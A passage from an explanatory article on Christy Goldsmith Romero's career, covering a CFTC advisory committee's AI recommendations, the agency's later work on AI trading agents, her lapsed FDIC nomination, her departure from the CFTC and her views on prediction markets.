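Accounts of the second recommendation differ in strength, and the committee's own wording is the best guide. The committee asked the CFTC to "consider" a framework and mentioned a rule based on NIST's as a possible outcome. The CFTC's *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* (2024) omit that qualification and record the subcommittee as recommending that the CFTC adopt NIST's framework. In the Brookings summary, the roundtable would encourage firms to adopt it themselves. The committee gave a cautious yes to the question Goldsmith Romero had asked in January, and it advised against adding AI, at least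 at first, to the list of specific risks that firms must already manage.

The five recommendations address her question about intent less fully. None is a request for the powers in the Warner-Kennedy bill. The closest is the search for gaps in existing rules, which could eventually have led to one.

In recorded remarks that opened the meeting, Mersinger argued against special rules for AI. She wanted the CFTC to be technology-neutral, regulating outcomes rather than the choice of tools. Rules about a particular technology may be too broad and may not fit later technologies. The committee had conceded that existing duties to manage risk probably covered many of the dangers of AI. Sunil Cutinho, chief information officer of CME, made a different objection that also helped her case. He found the report confusing because it did not distinguish AI as a discipline from generative AI as one product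 of it, and regulators would struggle to write a good rule about something that a panel of experts had not clearly defined.

Her argument is strong on risk management and weaker on manipulation. Even if it is worded neutrally, a law that requires proof of intent favors machines in practice, because only people can be shown to have intended anything. Congress could close this gap, which worried Goldsmith Romero, in a technology-neutral way by penalizing firms for the effect of their orders, however they produced them. Johnson wanted tougher penalties but also said that the CFTC's approach should remain technology-neutral. Pham stressed existing methods for managing the risks of models.

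The members approved the report with 19 votes in favor and one abstention, which sent it to the commission. The report was not binding, because an advisory committee's views are not those of the CFTC.

Some of the CFTC's steps on AI came too early to result from the report. It asked for public comments on AI in January 2024 and named its first chief AI officer the day before the committee voted. In December 2024 its staff issued an advisory reminding firms of their existing duties when they use AI. The advisory resembles the guidance in the third recommendation, but the commission had not made NIST's framework compulsory or settled the question of intent by the time Goldsmith Romero left.

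In her farewell talk, she described the committee's advice as modest. She said the experts did not want to "step on the evolution of AI" and thought the CFTC's rules probably already required a lot. They gave her two new things to consider: governance requirements and NIST's framework. She had raised both in public four months before the report, so she and the committee influenced each other. When the moderator, Aaron Klein, asked what she wished she had done differently, she first named the retail customer definition, then said, "I would have liked to do a lot more on AI." She expected the technology to take off in finance, with mostly good effects.

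### Trading agents and the renamed committee

On 12 January 2026 the CFTC's new chairman, Michael Selig, relaunched her committee as the Innovation Advisory Committee, with himself as sponsor, according to Markets Media's *Chairman Selig Launches CFTC Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026) and Charltons Quantum's *US CFTC Launches Innovation Advisory Committee and Appoints 35 Member Panel*. He promised a balance of viewpoints that would include academics and public interest groups, but he drew the first members from the heads of companies, among them Shayne Coplan of the prediction market Polymarket and Tyler Winklevoss of the crypto exchange Gemini, as Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* (2026) reported. The full panel has 35 members. Goldsmith Romero's committee also had many industry members, but she had sought out AI researchers for it.

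In March he set up an Innovation Task Force to work with the committee on rules for three areas, including AI and autonomous systems (Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026)). The question has become more pressing with AI agents, programs that can place trades for a customer with little human involvement.

The renamed committee met for the first time on 20 August 2026. Participants urged the CFTC to regulate conduct rather than particular models, which was Mersinger's position two years earlier. One participant cited Regulation Automated Trading, an earlier CFTC proposal that caused an outcry because it would have given the agency access to firms' source code. The same participant recommended that the CFTC focus on ensuring that a responsible person or company can always be identified, whatever kind of system places an order (Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory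 Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026)). Goldsmith Romero had asked for similar accountability in 2024. In the wheat example, this recommendation would give the CFTC a firm to pursue, but the agency would still have to prove what the firm intended.

Participants also discussed security. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, argued that the most advanced AI models help defenders more than attackers because defenders can scan their own code before they use it, John Lothian News reported. Others proposed that developers prove mathematically that their trading software is correct.

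The task force then announced a series of public roundtables, the first of which, on 28 October, was to cover AI and "agentic finance" (CFTC (2026)). One of its two sessions was to examine whether the CFTC's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants, and how, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Selig has promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks, and he has asked the industry for advice (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reported in October that the CFTC is also building its own AI to police the markets, which is the role of the detectors in Wellman's arms race.

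## Why did she not become FDIC chair, and how did she leave the CFTC?

On 13 June 2024, President Biden announced that he would nominate Goldsmith Romero to chair the FDIC. Martin Gruenberg still held the job. In fall 2023, The Wall Street Journal had reported serious workplace misconduct at the agency. An independent investigation then found that the FDIC had failed to protect its staff from sexual harassment, discrimination and other mistreatment, according to Roll Call's *FDIC nominee promises ‘complete overhaul’ of agency culture*. The investigation also found some evidence of questionable behavior by Gruenberg relating to his temperament, but no allegation that he had sexually harassed or discriminated against anyone.

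Gruenberg said he would resign once the Senate confirmed a successor. According to American Banker's *Former inspectors general urge senators to confirm FDIC pick*, the agency would have deadlocked along party lines if he had left at once. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, wanted him out immediately and compared the arrangement to putting a bucket under a leaking roof instead of fixing it (Senate Banking Committee, *Scott Highlights Concerns with Biden Nominees’ Records, Qualifications*, 2024). But any delay in confirming Goldsmith Romero kept Gruenberg in charge.

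### The hearing of 11 July 2024

At her 2012 hearing, Goldsmith Romero had sat beside Jerome Powell and faced few questions. This time, she later recalled, senators questioned her for more than two hours.

Goldsmith Romero promised "a complete overhaul" of the FDIC's workplace culture. She wanted to encourage complaints, support employees who did the right thing, and turn the headquarters and scattered field offices into one organization. In her prepared testimony, she gave this a high priority but named no specific measures.

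Scott brought up Goldsmith Romero's own record as a manager. He said that whistleblowers had come forward about her approach and that employees had filed complaints at SIGTARP while she ran it. She replied that SIGTARP was not comparable to the FDIC, because nobody at SIGTARP had complained of sexual harassment and there had been only one finding against the office in 11 years. When Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked about the same complaints, Goldsmith Romero said that a good workplace has a complaints process that people feel safe using, and that the FDIC lacked one. She was right that the number of complaints proves little, since frightened employees may not file any. But she did not tell Warren what the one finding concerned, and Scott did not describe the whistleblowers' allegations in his opening remarks.

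The main policy question was the "Basel III endgame", a proposed rule that would make some of the largest banks hold more capital. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or the FDIC's insurance fund do. Banks and their lobbyists fiercely opposed the rule. Regulators were revising it, and Powell had told Congress that week that he favored publishing the revised version as a new proposal, which would allow another round of public comment.

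Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, pressed her to commit to the same course. She said a new proposal was "always on the table" when a rule had drawn so many negative comments, but she would not commit to one because she had not seen the changes and only "broad and material" ones would require it. She also declined to promise to stand aside and leave the matter to the FDIC's vice chairman, Travis Hill, American Banker reported. Her answer about a new proposal was reasonable for someone outside the negotiations. Standing aside could have left the board with the same party deadlock that Gruenberg's immediate exit would have caused.

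### Was SIGTARP preparation for the FDIC?

Scott objected mainly to her lack of relevant experience. He said she had done little bank supervision or prudential policymaking, the writing of rules that keep banks solvent, and had never managed anything like the world's largest deposit insurer. Silicon Valley Bank had failed the year before. He thought it would be hard for her to learn on the job while dealing with Basel III and the FDIC's workplace problems.

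She gave her fullest reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, in an exchange printed in *At Hearing, Warren Highlights Christy Goldsmith Romero’s Decades of Experience* (2024), published by Warren's office. She said SIGTARP's investigators went into banks much as examiners do, tracking a bank's regular financial reports over time and looking for changes in its CAMELS rating, the confidential score that examiners give it. When a bank had failed, they worked out why. They often had more time than examiners but had to meet a higher standard of proof. More than 700 banks had taken part in TARP, and she said her office had investigated a three-digit number of them in depth.

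In *Statement by Christy Goldsmith Romero*, Goldsmith Romero (2024) also argued that her work on derivatives at the CFTC was relevant. The FDIC had recently found shortcomings related to derivatives in the "living wills", or plans for winding down a bank if it fails, of four large banks.

Her comparison with examiners is convincing when it comes to reading a bank's books. But a supervisor has to judge a bank while it is still open and order it to change, which SIGTARP had no power to do. Warren overlooked this difference when she told Goldsmith Romero that she had kept some banks open and closed others, since SIGTARP could do neither. Scott also had a point about prudential policy, because Goldsmith Romero had made rules only for derivatives. But that did not make her unusually unqualified. Warren said that the last Republican named to lead the agency had no experience with failed banks.

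Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, spoke in her support at the hearing, and Sherrod Brown, the committee's Democratic chairman, said he saw only partisan reasons to oppose her. Seven former inspectors general, including her old boss Neil Barofsky, later urged Brown and Scott to confirm her quickly, praising her integrity and record of reform. Their letter is good evidence of her reputation as a watchdog, but it does not address Scott's doubts about supervision. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the financial crisis, was better placed to address those doubts, and Goldsmith Romero later said Bair had backed her too.

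### Why the Senate never voted

No Democrat at the hearing hinted at voting against her. American Banker called the calendar her biggest obstacle, since few legislative days remained and Republicans could drag out the process. Democrats had hoped to advance the nomination before the August recess but did not, which left a crowded fall session and the weeks after the November election. Brown had said he wanted to move quickly, and as chairman he set the committee's agenda, so Republican resistance does not fully explain why the committee didn't vote that summer.

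Donald Trump won the election and Republicans won control of the next Senate. The nomination lapsed when the old Congress ended, and the Senate returned it in January 2025.

In her farewell talk at the Brookings Institution, Goldsmith Romero said that senators had treated her very well and that she had bipartisan support, but they "did not get to the vote in time before the election." She said she then decided not to go forward so that the president, evidently the incoming one, could make his own choice.

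This fits the reports about the calendar but adds a decision of her own. Democrats controlled the Senate until January, and her decision may help explain why they did not push the nomination through. She did not formally withdraw, as the CFTC says the Senate returned the nomination. Her claim of bipartisan support is harder to confirm. Warner, Warren and Brown are all Democrats, though Bair is a Republican.

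Aaron Klein, who interviewed her, doubted that the new administration would have let her serve a full five-year term if she had been confirmed, since Trump had already fired minority-party members of other regulatory agencies.

### Leaving the CFTC

On 26 February 2025, the CFTC announced that Goldsmith Romero would step down and retire from federal service once the Senate confirmed Brian Quintenz, a former commissioner whom Trump had nominated to lead the agency. The CFTC said she had fulfilled her term but did not say when it had ended. Terms last five years and she had served less than three, so she must have been finishing a predecessor's term. She could offer to wait for Quintenz because the law lets commissioners stay for a limited time after their terms expire.

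In the end she did not wait, and on 16 May she said she would leave at the end of the month. Banking Dive gives her last day as 31 May. Bloomberg Law's *CFTC to Dwindle to Two Members After Goldsmith Romero Departure* (2025) reports that the Senate Agriculture Committee had not yet announced a hearing date for Quintenz.

Quintenz never got the job. Trump nominated Michael Selig instead that fall. Selig was sworn in as chairman on 22 December 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Futures markets and crypto high on agenda of agency’s new leader*). The following July, Quintenz became an adviser to an industry group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets (Dawson, 2026, *Coalition for Prediction Markets names former CFTC commissioner as advisor*).

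Her exit was one of five in less than a year:

| Commissioner | Party | Left | Members remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostin Behnam | Democrat | 7 February 2025 | 4 |
| Summer Mersinger | Republican | 30 May 2025 | 3 |
| Christy Goldsmith Romero | Democrat | 31 May 2025 | 2 |
| Kristin Johnson | Democrat | September 2025 | 1 |
| Caroline Pham | Republican | December 2025 | 1 (Selig) |

Walt Lukken, the president of FIA and a former acting chairman of the CFTC, said in May 2025 that he could not think of another time when the agency had only one commissioner.

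### The case for a full commission

By the time Goldsmith Romero gave her farewell talk, on 27 May 2025 according to MeriTalk, there was a real possibility that the CFTC would have only one member. She argued that a full, bipartisan commission makes better rules because its members have different expertise and change one another's minds. One may have spent a career on financial stability, another on protecting customers. She said she had persuaded her colleagues on some matters and they had persuaded her on others. Such a commission also has more people to work with other regulators, at home and abroad.

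She also thought its rules would last longer. When commissioners vote along party lines, the losing side tends to reverse the result when it returns to power. Markets then face big swings between regulation and deregulation whenever the White House changes party, and businesses cannot plan. She wanted regulators to stay on a steady path, and warned the new administration not to remove the "load bearing resilience" that reforms after 2008 had built into the markets. She was especially worried about Congress giving the CFTC new powers over crypto while one person ran it.

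The fate of her own cyber resilience rule counts against the argument about lasting rules, since a unanimous vote didn't protect the proposal once most of the people who voted for it had left. Her argument about debate is stronger, because a lone commissioner has no colleagues to persuade.

A reporter asked whether one or two commissioners could still issue rules. Goldsmith Romero left the legal question to the agency's lawyers but said it would become more difficult. Selig tried to do so despite the shortage of members, and in June 2026 the CFTC published its first proposed rules for prediction markets over fierce opposition from gambling and financial interests (Marquez, 2026, *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*). A week later, futures industry commentator Lothian (2026) called for a full bipartisan commission on much the same grounds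 as Goldsmith Romero, adding that concentrated power invites lobbying and legal challenges (*The CFTM’s One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy*).

### Georgetown and prediction markets

Goldsmith Romero joined the faculty of Georgetown Law, where she had taught part-time. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoEconomics Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to its *Christy Goldsmith Romero*. In 2026 she spoke publicly about prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract typically pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 62 cents implies a chance of about 62 percent. The two biggest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, handled about $24 billion in bets in April 2026, roughly 12 times as much as a year earlier.

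At a 14 April event transcribed in Brookings' *The Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026), she explained why the CFTC has authority over these contracts and where she thought it had been too passive. Platforms offer them as swaps, a kind of derivative. To count as a swap, a contract must pay out depending on whether an event happens, and the event must have potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. She thought a game's result might have such consequences, but she was more doubtful about the color of the Gatorade that players pour over the winning coach, which people had also traded on. An exchange can list a contract 24 hours after certifying that the contract meets the rules, so the CFTC has to step in if it has doubts.

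Congress also allowed the CFTC to prohibit contracts that involve war, assassination, terrorism, gaming or violations of state law. Goldsmith Romero asked whether a contract on the ouster of Iran's leader should have gone ahead, since it might fall under war. She thought the CFTC was choosing not to use this power.

Elections were her "line to draw in the sand". Her objection did not depend on the definition of a swap, since elections have obvious economic consequences. She feared manipulation, because the stakes were so high and the CFTC had no expertise in elections. The agency also lacks expertise in baseball, but there it can rely on the league's integrity standards, and she welcomed the agency's agreement with Major League Baseball to do so.

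In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are Prediction Markets Forecasting Tools or Virtual Casinos?* of 5 May, she acknowledged that the CFTC's legal case was weak. Congress had not put elections on its list, but the commission had treated them as a form of gaming and a matter of state law. Kalshi sued and won in 2024, a defeat she called "hard, but not unexpected". She said it made the CFTC wary of interpreting "gaming", and the new administration then loosened its approach further. While she was a commissioner, the CFTC had proposed a rule on what counts as gaming, but it later withdrew the proposal. She said the agency can add new categories by rule, which would be a firmer basis for banning election contracts than interpreting "gaming" broadly.

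Her Georgetown Law profile says that the CFTC "expanded trading in digital assets and prediction markets" during her tenure, but trading in election contracts expanded because the CFTC lost in court.

### The CFTC in December 2026

Selig was still the only commissioner in early December 2026. The agency's staff and enforcement actions had fallen sharply during Trump's second term, even as it took on new rules for crypto and prediction markets (Garrett, 2026, *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks*).

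On 12 November the White House sent the Senate nominees for two CFTC seats and two SEC seats, according to EconoTimes' *White House Sends Four Nominees for CFTC and SEC Seats to Senate* (2026). The CFTC nominees are Nathan Anonick, a Republican, and Matthew Rowland, a Democrat. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved both unanimously on 30 November. If the full Senate confirms them, the CFTC will have three members and two empty seats. According to Marquez's *CFTC nominations advance to full Senate following committee approval* (2026), the nominations will expire, as Goldsmith Romero's FDIC nomination did, unless the Senate acts before the new Congress convenes on 3 January.
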